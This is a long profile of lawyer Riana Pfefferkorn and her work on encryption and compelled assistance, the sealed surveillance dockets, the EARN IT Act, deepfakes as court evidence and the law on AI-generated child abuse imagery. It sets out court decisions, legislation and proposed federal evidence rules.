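# Riana Pfefferkorn: from technology litigation to AI policy at Stanford

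## Legal training, law practice and encryption policy, to 2020

Riana Pfefferkorn is an American lawyer who studies law and policy on new technologies, including encryption, digital surveillance and AI. She joined Stanford University in 2015 as Cryptography Fellow at the Center for Internet and Society, a technology-law program at the law school, and by June 2019 was its Associate Director of Surveillance and Cybersecurity. She later became a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory and, in summer 2024, a policy fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's biographical page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. In her first five years at Stanford she worked mostly on encryption and surveillance, and in 2018 she also began writing about deepfakes as courtroom evidence.

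Pfefferkorn volunteered at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, when she was in college. She told the software company ExpressVPN (2020), in an interview for its blog, that she went to law school to work on issues involving both technology and civil liberties. She earned her undergraduate degree at Whitman College and her law degree at the University of Washington. As a law student she interned for Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which later decided one of her own cases. She then clerked for Judge Bruce McGiverin at the federal trial court in Puerto Rico.

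She then joined Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati as an associate in its Internet Strategy & Litigation group. Stanford Law School's *Riana Pfefferkorn* lists both lawsuits and client advice among her work there, on subjects including privacy, consumer protection, trade secrets and intermediary liability, which is the legal responsibility of online services for what their users post. The main US statute on intermediary liability, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, blocks most civil suits and state prosecutions of platforms over their users' words. The group's clients are largely platforms. The firm currently lists Google, Dropbox and Pinterest among them, and says the group defends clients in privacy suits and advises early-stage start-ups on product development and legal risk. This background matters because her later positions on Section 230 and encryption often coincide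 with what platforms want.

At Stanford, she moved from client work to research on a fellowship funded by the university's Cyber Initiative. She was to examine how governments, in the United States and elsewhere, force companies to decrypt data or influence the design of their products. She also co-taught a course on cybersecurity.

### Encryption and compelled assistance

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company that carries the message cannot produce a readable copy even when a judge orders it to. Device encryption locks the data stored on a phone behind the owner's passcode.

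Both can leave police with a valid warrant but no data they can read. Investigators have therefore sought technical-assistance orders, which compel a company to help them reach the data. Some surveillance statutes expressly provide for such help. Where none does, the government has turned to the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The reach of both kinds of authority was unsettled when Pfefferkorn arrived at Stanford, including whether either could force a company to weaken its own product.

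The best-known test came in February 2016, when a federal court in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a gunman accused of killing fourteen people in San Bernardino. Apple had redesigned the iPhone in 2014 so that even the company could not get past a passcode. It refused to comply, arguing that doing so would weaken security for all its customers. More than seventy groups and individuals filed briefs, according to *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2019), a filing by Granick, Crocker and colleagues that Pfefferkorn also signed. The FBI then found a third party able to open the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on whether Apple could be compelled to help. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year.

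### The petition to unseal technical-assistance orders

Apple's fight was unusual because it took place in public. Investigators normally apply for surveillance orders without the target's knowledge, and the papers can stay under seal indefinitely. On September 28, 2016, Pfefferkorn and Jennifer Granick, a colleague at the Center, asked the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, which covers much of Silicon Valley, to unseal its surveillance records. They represented themselves. The Apple dispute and an earlier one over the email service Lavabit partly inspired them, according to the Benton Institute's *Researchers ask federal court to unseal years of surveillance records*.

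They wanted the court to give a case number and a public docket entry to every surveillance matter under four statutes, and to open the existing docket sheets, which index the papers in each case. They also asked for the papers themselves if they concerned technical assistance, from January 1, 2006 up to six months before any ruling in their favor. In the future, they wanted the court to review sealed files periodically and release anything that no longer needed secrecy.

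The petition rested on two rights. Under the First Amendment, judges in the Ninth Circuit apply a test of "experience and logic." They consider whether the public has historically had access to this kind of record or proceeding, and whether openness would help the process work well. Even if a record passes, the government can keep it closed by showing a compelling reason. The common law gives the public an older and weaker right to inspect court records, which a judge may balance against other interests. Pfefferkorn and Granick relied mostly on the logic part of the First Amendment test. They said that during a public argument over encryption, citizens should be able to learn whether the law already lets the government force private companies to help it read encrypted messages, or to switch on the microphones in televisions and home assistants.

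After the first hearing in the case, on May 4, 2017, Granick (2017) reported in *CIS Progress in Unsealing Surveillance Records* that Magistrate Judge Kandis Westmore planned to look into how unsealing could work. Seven weeks later, Westmore refused an interim request for the 2006 to 2011 dockets as overbroad. On December 18, 2018, she recommended that the court deny the whole petition, analyzing the First Amendment claim statute by statute (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Report and Recommendation to Deny Petition*, 2018).

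| Statute | What it allows | Why Westmore found no First Amendment right |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Interception of communications as they happen | Congress requires judges to seal the applications, and the public has never had access to them |
| Stored Communications Act | Demands to a provider for stored messages and account records | The orders resemble subpoenas more than search warrants, and disclosure could expose investigative methods |
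| Pen Register Act | Recording who contacts whom, without the content | The statute directs sealing, and the orders also differ from traditional warrants |
| All Writs Act | Orders to third parties to give non-burdensome help | The orders sought here serve surveillance orders that carry no right of access themselves |

Westmore was more receptive to the petitioners' common-law argument. She accepted a presumption of access to records under every statute in the table except the Wiretap Act, but held that the work involved outweighed it. She cited a similar case in Washington, D.C., brought by the journalist Jason Leopold. Prosecutors there had spent a total of eight and a half hours extracting fifteen facts from each of 24 pen-register files, and the remaining 2,224 files would have taken about 788 hours. Westmore also doubted that one judge could undo her colleagues' sealing orders or rewrite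 a whole court's procedures. She still said the petitioners had "valid concerns" and urged the court to work on them by other means.

Chief Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the district court considered their objections afresh and denied the petition in *In re Granick* on May 20, 2019. She did, however, reject the Justice Department's argument that the two researchers lacked standing, the personal stake required to bring a case in federal court. The department had claimed that their interest in the records was no different from any other citizen's, but Hamilton held that the harm to their research was concrete enough.

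On the merits she adopted Westmore's recommendation in full and added her own analysis of ordinary search warrants, which Westmore had not covered. This was the petitioners' best ground, because the Ninth Circuit already recognizes a strong common-law presumption in favor of opening warrant papers once an investigation has ended. Hamilton found that the presumption gave way. A judge had approved the sealing of each record, so a judge would have to decide on unsealing each one, after hearing any objections from informants, victims or people whom prosecutors had investigated and never charged. The sealed files existed only on paper. The court had opened 12,243 miscellaneous criminal cases between January 2006 and November 2018, and she estimated that 11,874 of them, about 97 percent, remained under seal. (Westmore had put the number of such cases at roughly 19,750 for a shorter period, a mismatch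 that rather supports the petitioners' complaint about the state of the docket.)

Pfefferkorn and Granick answered that the court had created the burden itself, since a docketing system that recorded basic public information would have made the search easy. Hamilton replied that judges had authorized the sealing, and that defendants can challenge investigative methods once prosecutors bring charges. That is a fair answer for cases that end in an indictment, but it does little for other cases and doesn't address applications that judges refused. By Hamilton's account, clerks opened a surveillance case only after a judge had granted the application, so a judge's refusal to make a company break its encryption would have left no docket entry to unseal.

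Hamilton sent the requests for future reform to a committee on public access that she had formed and to which the petitioners had been invited, but she would not keep the lawsuit open while the committee deliberated. Pfefferkorn wrote in *Court Denies Petition to Unseal Its Perma-Sealed Surveillance Docket* (2019) that 32 months of litigation had not unsealed a single page. The reasoning about workload failed in Washington, where the federal appeals court in July 2020 reversed the Leopold decision that both California judges had drawn on. The court called public access to court records "the duty and responsibility of the Judicial Branch." That ruling does not bind courts in California, and it came more than a year too late for the petition.

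### The Facebook Messenger appeal

Meanwhile, Pfefferkorn was pursuing a narrower case. In the summer of 2018, while investigating the MS-13 gang, the Justice Department tried to make Facebook wiretap Messenger voice calls. Facebook reportedly answered that the calls were end-to-end encrypted and that to comply it would have to rewrite the app's code, weakening the app for everyone. The department asked a federal judge in the Eastern District of California to hold the company in contempt, and the judge refused in a sealed opinion. The public knew of all this only from press reports.

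Pfefferkorn, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Granick now worked, asked the court that November to release the opinion and the docket sheet. This time the request was narrow. In their appeal brief, Granick and colleagues said they were not seeking the wiretap application or the names of suspects. They wanted the judge's interpretation of the law and proposed that the court redact the rest. They argued that while the only ruling on the question stayed secret, technology companies could not know their duties and Congress could not decide whether to change them.

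The trial judge turned them down in February 2019. At the appeal hearing in April 2020, a government lawyer said that unsealing would harm a continuing prosecution, Nakashima (2020) reported for the *Washington Post*, which was a party to the case. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the denial on July 22 in *United States Department of Justice v. American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2020). They held that such papers fail the experience-and-logic test while an investigation is open, and that the need for secrecy would defeat any common-law claim. In their two-page decision, the judges did not discuss redaction, which was central to the movants' case. They left the decision unpublished, so it sets no precedent, which Pfefferkorn called "the only small mercy" in *We Won't Find Out How the DOJ Tried to Force Facebook* (2020).

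### Evidence to the Australian Parliament

In 2018, the Australian government proposed the Assistance and Access Bill, which later became law. The bill would let officials serve notices requiring technology companies to help them access data. Under section 317ZG, no notice could require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its security. The government read "systemic" to exclude measures aimed at a particular device, reasoning that these would leave the product secure for everybody else.

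In her *Comments for Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) review* (2018), Pfefferkorn attacked that distinction. She predicted that agencies would accumulate many locked devices and send a notice for each, and that other governments would demand the same treatment. Because software is slow and expensive to make, she argued, companies would keep one tool and adapt it rather than write and destroy a new one each time. The exception for a single device would then become a standing way into all of them. Code written in haste to meet a deadline would also have flaws that others might exploit. She offered no record of actual notices to support this forecast of how companies would behave, though the economics she described are ordinary.

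A revised draft let the company and the Attorney-General jointly appoint an outside expert to judge whether a proposed notice would create a systemic weakness. Pfefferkorn pointed out that the Attorney-General only had to "consider" the expert's report and could issue the notice regardless. The draft also had no provision for withdrawing a notice that turned out to do widespread damage. Parliament passed the bill in December. Pfefferkorn also gave the committee oral testimony that, like her early written comments, dealt largely with cybersecurity. By the following June, after police raids on Australian journalists, she was asking the committee to repeal the act. In *Raids on Journalists by Australian Police Underscore Need for Assistance and Access* (2019), she added that the act was hurting the country's technology companies.

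### The EARN IT Act

In 2020 the encryption debate moved to Congress and to Section 230, which she knew from practice. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had drafted the EARN IT Act to combat child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online. Platforms would lose their immunity from civil suits and state prosecutions over CSAM unless they "earned" it by certifying that they followed a set of best practices or by persuading a court that they had taken other reasonable measures. A fifteen-member commission would write the practices, each needing ten votes to be adopted, and the Attorney General could change them before they took effect.

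In a January essay, Pfefferkorn argued that the draft bill would lead to a ban on encryption even though it never mentioned one (Stanford CIS, 2020). Providers cannot scan files for CSAM if they cannot see them, so a commission with at least four law-enforcement members, answering to an Attorney General hostile to encryption, would very likely condemn end-to-end encryption. Yet federal law expressly permits it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to keep their networks open to wiretaps, but it exempts online services and allows even carriers to encrypt calls without keeping a key. The bill would thus expose companies to ruinous lawsuits for using encryption that CALEA allows. Pfefferkorn called this a "bait-and-switch" because Congress was unwilling to amend CALEA, while Section 230 was unpopular enough to attack.

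She also thought the bill unnecessary and unlikely to work. Section 230 has never stopped federal prosecutors from charging a platform, and a separate statute already requires providers to report the CSAM they find. She wrote that if Congress wanted providers to search for CSAM, it should amend that statute openly. Sites devoted to abuse material already do not qualify for immunity, so the threat of losing it would not change their behavior. Offenders who stayed on mainstream services could encrypt their files before sending them.

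The sponsors introduced the bill that March and presented it at a Senate hearing as a way to make technology companies fight child exploitation, as Common Dreams (2020) reported. They denied that it would be used to undermine encryption, a denial that Techdirt rejected in a hostile account headlined *Senators Pretend That EARN IT Act Wouldn't Be Used To Undermine Encryption*. The sponsors had a stronger argument, which Pfefferkorn's own essay concedes in a footnote. Victims of CSAM have a federal right to sue, but Section 230 bars them from using it against a platform over what its users posted. Prosecutors' power to bring charges does not help a victim who wants damages. But a bill confined to that gap could have lifted the bar without creating a commission or giving the Attorney General a veto.

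The March text contained changes meant to meet constitutional objections. Pfefferkorn told *WIRED* that these were attempts "to cure procedural problems" and left the main defect in place, in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The EARN IT Act Is a Sneak Attack on Encryption*. In June, Graham made the sponsors' denial harder to accept by joining two other Republican senators in proposing the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act. Pfefferkorn described this bill in *There's Now an Even Worse Anti-Encryption Bill Than EARN IT* (2020) as an outright ban on end-to-end encryption in online services, and warned readers against treating the earlier bill as a reasonable compromise by comparison. That August, she told ExpressVPN that opposition to encryption was bipartisan and that a change of president would not end the dispute. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended.

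## Deepfakes as court evidence, 2018 to 2020

Pfefferkorn became interested in deepfakes in the spring of 2018, while her petition to unseal surveillance records was still before Judge Westmore. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. She was teaching a Stanford course on cybersecurity law and policy with Dan Boneh, a computer scientist, and Andrew Grotto, a Hoover Institution fellow who had worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House. In the final class, Boneh and Grotto discussed a paper on deepfakes they were writing together, she told The Recorder, a California legal newspaper, in March 2019.

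The subject appealed to her because it raised the problem of authentication, which she knew from encryption. In cryptography, authentication means confirming that a message comes from its apparent sender and that nobody has changed it on the way. Encryption is little help to someone chatting with an impostor. In evidence law, authentication means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it says it is. Pfefferkorn observed that in both fields the proof people want depends on the setting, so a juror in a criminal trial will want more than a friend exchanging texts.

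Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists items that parties can authenticate without calling a witness. Two additions that took effect at the end of 2017 let parties authenticate some electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of testimony in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a "process of digital identification" confirms the copy. This process usually compares hashes, which are short strings that are calculated from a file's contents and change if anyone alters the file.

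Pfefferkorn expected the additions to save time, but she warned the students that they would be no "magic bullet" against deepfakes. Boneh had taught the class that people can also tamper with watermarks and cryptographic signatures on video. Matching hashes prove that a copy is faithful to the file it came from, but not that the original file is authentic.

She first wrote about the subject for practicing lawyers. In March 2019, the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, posted *'Deepfakes'*, an excerpt from her longer article *Too Good to Be True?*, which ran in the association's magazine that September. With funding from Microsoft, she then expanded the article into *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020) for Boston University's Public Interest Law Journal. Most legal scholars were writing about how to punish deepfakes or compensate their victims. Practitioners had paid more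 attention to the problem of deepfakes as evidence, and Pfefferkorn credits Jonathan Mraunac, a Chicago lawyer, with being the first to raise it, in July 2018.

### The argument for keeping the existing rules

Pfefferkorn argues that courts do not need a higher standard for admitting video. She notes that they have handled forged documents for centuries and doctored photographs for about 150 years. In 1869, prosecutors charged a "spirit photographer" with fraud for claiming that he could photograph ghosts. Professional photographers testified that in his pictures the shadow of the living sitter pointed one way and the ghost's another. Pfefferkorn takes the trial as early evidence that courts are used to fakes, and adds that Photoshop did not destroy belief in photographs either. But she says in a footnote that the spirit photographer won his case, so the trial does not show that courts can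 catch fakes.

She then turns to Rule 901, the general standard for authentication. The party offering an exhibit needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, and the judge does not have to be convinced. An eyewitness can testify that a video shows the scene accurately, and so can someone who was not there but recognizes the people and the place. This standard is easy to meet, but the other side can demand the original file, cross-examine the witness and call forensic experts. In a British custody dispute, a mother produced a recording in which the father seemed to threaten her. His lawyers obtained the original file, studied its metadata (stored details about how and when a file was made) and showed that she had doctored the recording.

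Pfefferkorn acknowledges that although nobody can witness an event that never happened, an honest witness might still recognize the face and voice in a deepfake and vouch for it. She also notes that some courts accept footage from automatic cameras without an eyewitness, and many treat official archives as trustworthy. But in 2018 a researcher tested five models of police body camera and found that on four of them an intruder could download footage, edit it and put it back without leaving a trace.

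Her confidence therefore depends heavily on experts being able to tell real from fake once somebody raises a doubt, and her evidence on that was mixed even in 2020. She cites a forensic video analyst who was sure that fakes would stay out of court, but notes that a public relations firm had written the story. She also quotes a 2019 paper in which Boneh, Grotto and colleagues called detection "likely to be a losing battle or at best a stalemate."

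A stricter rule would also have drawbacks. In *People v. Beckley* (2010), a California appeals court rejected a photograph from MySpace because neither an eyewitness nor an expert had vouched for it, reasoning that anyone could fake a picture with Photoshop. Another California panel abandoned that approach in 2015. In *People v. Gonzales* (2019), a Colorado appeals court held that the mere possibility of fakery does not justify strict rules in every case, though judges should usually look harder when the opponent makes a plausible claim of fakery. Pfefferkorn sides with the later decisions. Only a handful of people could testify as experts on deepfakes, and they could charge fees that many honest people, unlike corporations and wealthy litigants, could not afford.

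She also worried that jurors would stop believing genuine evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once convincing fakes are known to exist. Pfefferkorn suggested that courts might eventually also see a "reverse CSI effect." The "CSI effect" is the supposed tendency of jurors who watch television crime dramas to expect high-tech forensics in ordinary cases. In the reverse effect, jurors would discount an authentic video unless the party offering it used sophisticated technology to prove it was real. Apps that certify a video as it is recorded could make this worse by casting suspicion on everything filmed without them. She had no studies of jurors showing that the effect existed.

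### A disputed phone video

Her magazine article opens with a client who shows his lawyer a video he says he took on his phone. In it, the defendant says something that would win the client's case. The defendant's lawyers say the video is fake.

The client's lawyer must first decide whether to offer the video. She may not offer one she knows is fake, and she may refuse to offer one she reasonably believes is fake. If she goes ahead, the client can testify that he made the recording and that it shows what happened, which will normally satisfy Rule 901. To keep the video out, the defendant needs evidence of his own. It is easiest to swear that he never said the words, but this exposes him to attacks on his credibility, and in a criminal case he has a right not to testify. He can also ask for the phone and the original file and hire an expert to look for signs of editing. The jury then sees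 the video if the judge decides that a reasonable juror could still find it genuine.

Even after the court admits the video, the defendant's lawyer may urge jurors to give it little weight, and the party offering it may need an expert to reassure them. Pfefferkorn thinks legal ethics should keep defense lawyers from calling a video fake just to weaken the other side when they do not reasonably believe it is. But she concedes that the ban on frivolous arguments leaves "ample wiggle room."

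The 2020 article gives a harder example, set in the near future. A bystander with a cheap phone films alleged police brutality. The officers' body cameras certify their footage as they record, but that footage is shaky and muffled, and it seems to cast doubt on the plaintiff's story. The bystander's video is much clearer and supports the plaintiff. The officers' lawyers call it a deepfake. The plaintiff cannot afford an expert and the bystander would make a vulnerable witness, so the plaintiff's lawyer withdraws the video.

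Pfefferkorn tells this story to show whom a higher bar for authenticating evidence would hurt. But her plaintiff loses the video under the existing low bar, because defending it would cost too much. Keeping Rule 901 unchanged would not have saved the video, though an affordable expert might have.

### The case for stricter rules

Agnieszka McPeak, a law professor at Gonzaga University, thought the existing standard was too lenient. In *The Threat of Deepfakes in Litigation*, McPeak (2021) began with how states treat social media posts. Maryland courts look for testimony from the author or another knowledgeable witness, a forensic search of the device, or confirmation from the platform. Texas courts will let a jury see a post based on circumstantial details, such as photographs and an email address that match the defendant. McPeak thought Maryland's approach was too expensive to require in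 every case, and the Texas approach was too lenient for deepfakes because it assumes that jurors can judge a recording by watching or listening to it.

She proposed that judges demand more and better circumstantial evidence about where a recording came from and whom it shows, but not always require an expert. Her best example is voice identification. Rule 901 lets a witness who knows a person's voice identify it on a recording, but a good voice clone can fool that witness. She does not specify how much more evidence is enough, so judges would have to decide case by case.

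Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, were more concerned about how a recording affects jurors. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (2025), they explain that when both sides have credible evidence about a voicemail, the jury must hear it to decide whether it is real. They cite research suggesting that jurors may be unable to put such a recording out of their minds even if they conclude that it is probably fake. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if its danger of unfair prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value, but a suspected deepfake will often be among the most relevant exhibits in a case. Grossman and Grimm would therefore change the test. If the opponent showed that a jury could reasonably find that AI was used to fabricate the recording, the judge would exclude it unless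 its value outweighed the prejudice.

Pfefferkorn's 2020 article contains a better answer to McPeak than to Grossman and Grimm. She endorses *Gonzales*, and so accepts closer scrutiny where there is a concrete reason for doubt. She objects mainly to imposing the expense on everyone else. She does not address jurors who cannot forget a fake. In a September 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, she repeated that the authentication rules needed no change, calling deepfakes "a new flavor of a very old problem." Grossman and Grimm concede that courts can probably manage with the current rules, though they think new ones would help considerably.

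### The prediction in practice

Pfefferkorn also told Stanford HAI that the liar's dividend had already appeared in a wrongful-death suit against Tesla and in one of the January 6 prosecutions. The Tesla suit followed the death of Walter Huang, whose car crashed in 2018 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. His family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on Autopilot's safety. Tesla's lawyers objected that Musk could not recall the details and was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called this position deeply troubling and, in a tentative ruling in 2023, ordered Musk to testify. At the 2022 trial of January 6 defendant Guy Reffitt, his lawyer raised the possibility of deepfakes, but the jury convicted him.

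Lawyers have evidently given in to the temptation that Pfefferkorn foresaw, and courts handled both of these cases with ordinary procedure. The cases were fairly easy, though, because Musk had spoken in public and many cameras had recorded the Capitol riot. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court also rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. According to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the Council has since cited that decision in guidance that, like Pfefferkorn, relies on existing evidence law. Neither the cases nor the guidance shows how often convincing fakes go undetected.

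*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave federal authorities fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. No one has shown that the informant used AI, and the material did not have to satisfy Rule 901 to support the indictment, because the rules of evidence do not apply to grand juries. The case is still a concern because most federal defendants plead guilty, often before any judge has considered whether the evidence is authentic, while Pfefferkorn's safeguards mostly operate at or just before trial.

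### Federal rule changes by late 2026

The committee of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts federal evidence rules has been working on two proposals. Proposed Rule 707 deals with output that everyone agrees came from a machine. If a party offered such output without an expert, it would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. Draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected deepfakes, which makes it directly relevant to Pfefferkorn's argument.

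In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing Rule 707 for public comment. It kept Rule 901(c) in reserve in case deepfakes became a problem, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* reports. A year later the committee decided not to proceed with Rule 707 and put off both subjects for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

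According to Brinsa, the latest working draft of Rule 901(c), dated September 15, 2026, has two steps. A party alleging a deepfake must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated the item with generative AI. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A bare accusation against the phone video would achieve nothing, as Pfefferkorn would wish. But if the defendant could point to missing metadata and an unexplained edit, the client's testimony would ordinarily no longer be enough, and the client would probably need an expert before the jury could see the video. That partly addresses Grossman and Grimm's concern, but it also imposes the burden Pfefferkorn warned about.

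The committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on October 15. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told it that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. This undercuts Pfefferkorn's 2020 observation that many fakes were easy to spot. It is also a problem for her opponents, since a stricter rule would still require some way to determine whether evidence is authentic. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article that makes the general objection that the rules leave authenticity to judges and jurors on the unstated assumption that they can tell genuine media from synthetic.

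Courts can still investigate where a file came from. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. By Brinsa's count, at most two of them concern what a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest include gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Lawyers can investigate these under the current Rule 901.

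The best argument for waiting is that federal judges have seen few such disputes. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge an image or recording as a deepfake, most of them only once. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned, and it left out state courts, where most family disputes are heard. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Even if officials revive the project, Grossman and Grimm estimate that a new rule can take four years or more to adopt. Until then, federal courts will keep authenticating video under the standard that Pfefferkorn defended in 2020.

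## The Stanford Internet Observatory and the law of AI-generated abuse imagery, 2020 to 2024

On December 1, 2020, Pfefferkorn became a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, part of the university's Cyber Policy Center. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had founded the Observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse online platforms. Its work on false claims about elections and vaccines drew the most attention, but it also had a child-safety program. In *New Role at Stanford*, Pfefferkorn said she would keep working on encryption, surveillance and cybersecurity. Her first large project there was about encryption, and it led her toward child safety.

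### A survey of safety techniques

Lawmakers who want platforms to police their users often have in mind software that scans what people send and store, which end-to-end encryption defeats. Pfefferkorn asked online services what they relied on. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) calls a technique "content-dependent" if the provider must be able to read users' files and messages at will, and "content-oblivious" otherwise. Content-oblivious techniques include metadata analysis and user reports, because a person who receives an abusive message can pass it on even if the provider cannot read it.

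The services that responded together had billions of users, although some were small. The discussion site MetaFilter told its members in *How MeFi (and other providers) deal with trust & safety issues* (2021) that it had taken part. More of the services used abuse reporting than any other detection method, but their reporting tools did not consistently cover the kinds of abuse users might encounter.

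Respondents also ranked the techniques by usefulness and put user reports first for most kinds of abuse. Content-dependent and content-oblivious techniques tied for spam and for child sexual exploitation other than imagery. For abuse imagery, however, the providers strongly favored automated scanning. Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand* therefore concludes that encryption harms detection of abuse imagery most.

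This helps Pfefferkorn against anyone who says encryption makes a service impossible to police. It helps her less against the sponsors of the EARN IT Act, because CSAM was the one category for which providers thought scanning was the best tool. The survey also recorded only what providers believed about their tools, not how much abuse each tool caught.

### David Thiel's research and the Lawfare paper

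In 2023 journalists and policymakers began asking the Observatory about explicit images made with generative AI. David Thiel, its chief technologist, looked into the issue with Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child exploitation. In *How to Fight Computer-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 2024 episode of the Lawfare Podcast, Thiel said Thorn had seen almost no AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2022 and then a significant increase. AI-generated CSAM was still a small share of what offenders traded.

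That December, Thiel published a study of LAION-5B, a list of links to almost six billion web images that developers had used to train image generators. Working with child-safety organizations, he confirmed that at least 1,000 of the links had led to known CSAM. The organization behind the list withdrew it, but many people already had copies.

Pfefferkorn writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that Thiel's work with Thorn inspired a legal paper. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the paper in February 2024 in its Digital Social Contract series. The Knight Foundation and Meta paid for the series, and Lawfare states that neither had a say in the choice of topics or the editing. Meta still had an interest in the subject because it sends more CSAM reports than any other company.

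### Which images the First Amendment protects

Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) begins with two kinds of speech that the Constitution leaves unprotected for different reasons. Obscenity is unprotected, whether or not anyone was harmed, because courts consider it worthless. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

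In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states could also ban sexual material made with real children, obscene or not, because making and circulating it harms the children. A journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone may have serious value, and so may not be obscene, but states can still ban it under *Ferber*.

Congress went further in 1996 and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production," so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply. The government argued that such images could encourage abusers or help them groom children, and that they were part of the same market as real ones. It also warned that defendants would escape conviction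 by claiming that real photographs were fake. Kennedy answered that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

A year later, Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from." In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn told Evelyn Douek and Stamos, the hosts of the podcast Moderated Content, that Congress took the phrase from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Ashcroft*. She thought the new words meant much the same as the old. No court had ruled on them by 2024, probably because few computer images had looked real enough to qualify. The 2003 law also created a child-obscenity offense, Section 1466A, which applies even if the child does not exist. This offense would remain in force if the Court threw out the new definition too.

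Pfefferkorn applied these rules to generative AI as follows.

| Image | Statute | Can Congress ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene, with or without a real child | Section 1466A, child obscenity | Yes, under *Miller*, with doubt about private possession at home |
| Alters a picture of an identifiable child | Section 2252A, child pornography | Yes, in the view of most appeals courts, because the child suffers when it circulates |
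| Comes from a model trained on real abuse images | Section 2252A | Probably, because using the images harms the children in them again |
| Realistic, but none of the above | Section 2252A, under "indistinguishable from" | Probably not, under *Ashcroft* |

The second row already covered the fake nudes that teenagers at American schools were making of their classmates. Pfefferkorn said on Moderated Content that federal law plainly applied once someone shared such an image, though news reports often said that no law did, and she asked why the Justice Department was not enforcing it. One appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, treats an altered image as protected speech if nobody abused a child to make it, but it still let a prosecution for distributing one go ahead because of the harm to the child shown.

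Her view of training data was a prediction, since no court had considered the point. Proof would also be difficult, because investigators will often not know whether AI made an image, let alone what the model was trained on. And if abuse images in the training data make a model's output illegal, it is unclear which outputs that would cover. Pfefferkorn doubted that the reasoning could extend to output with no child or sexual content, and she did not want to criminalize people who had downloaded LAION-5B without knowing about the abuse images.

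Only a small part of the material in the last row is protected, because most sexual images of children are obscene. In 2022, for example, the Fifth Circuit reversed a child-obscenity conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent girl, which the court did not find patently offensive.

### Why platforms report everything

These distinctions matter to a court, but Pfefferkorn expected platforms to ignore them. Platforms must report any apparent violation of the child pornography statute to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes each report to the right police force. Platforms sent more than 31 million reports in 2022.

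A platform risks heavy fines, bad publicity and anger from Congress if it fails to report real CSAM, but is generally immune from liability if it reports a lawful image. Its moderators may not be able to tell a photograph from a good fake, and they cannot see what a model was trained on. Platforms were already reporting cartoons, which the law excludes, and photographs that parents had taken for a pediatrician. Pfefferkorn concluded that platforms would report AI images too and leave NCMEC and the police to sort them out, diverting attention from children in real danger.

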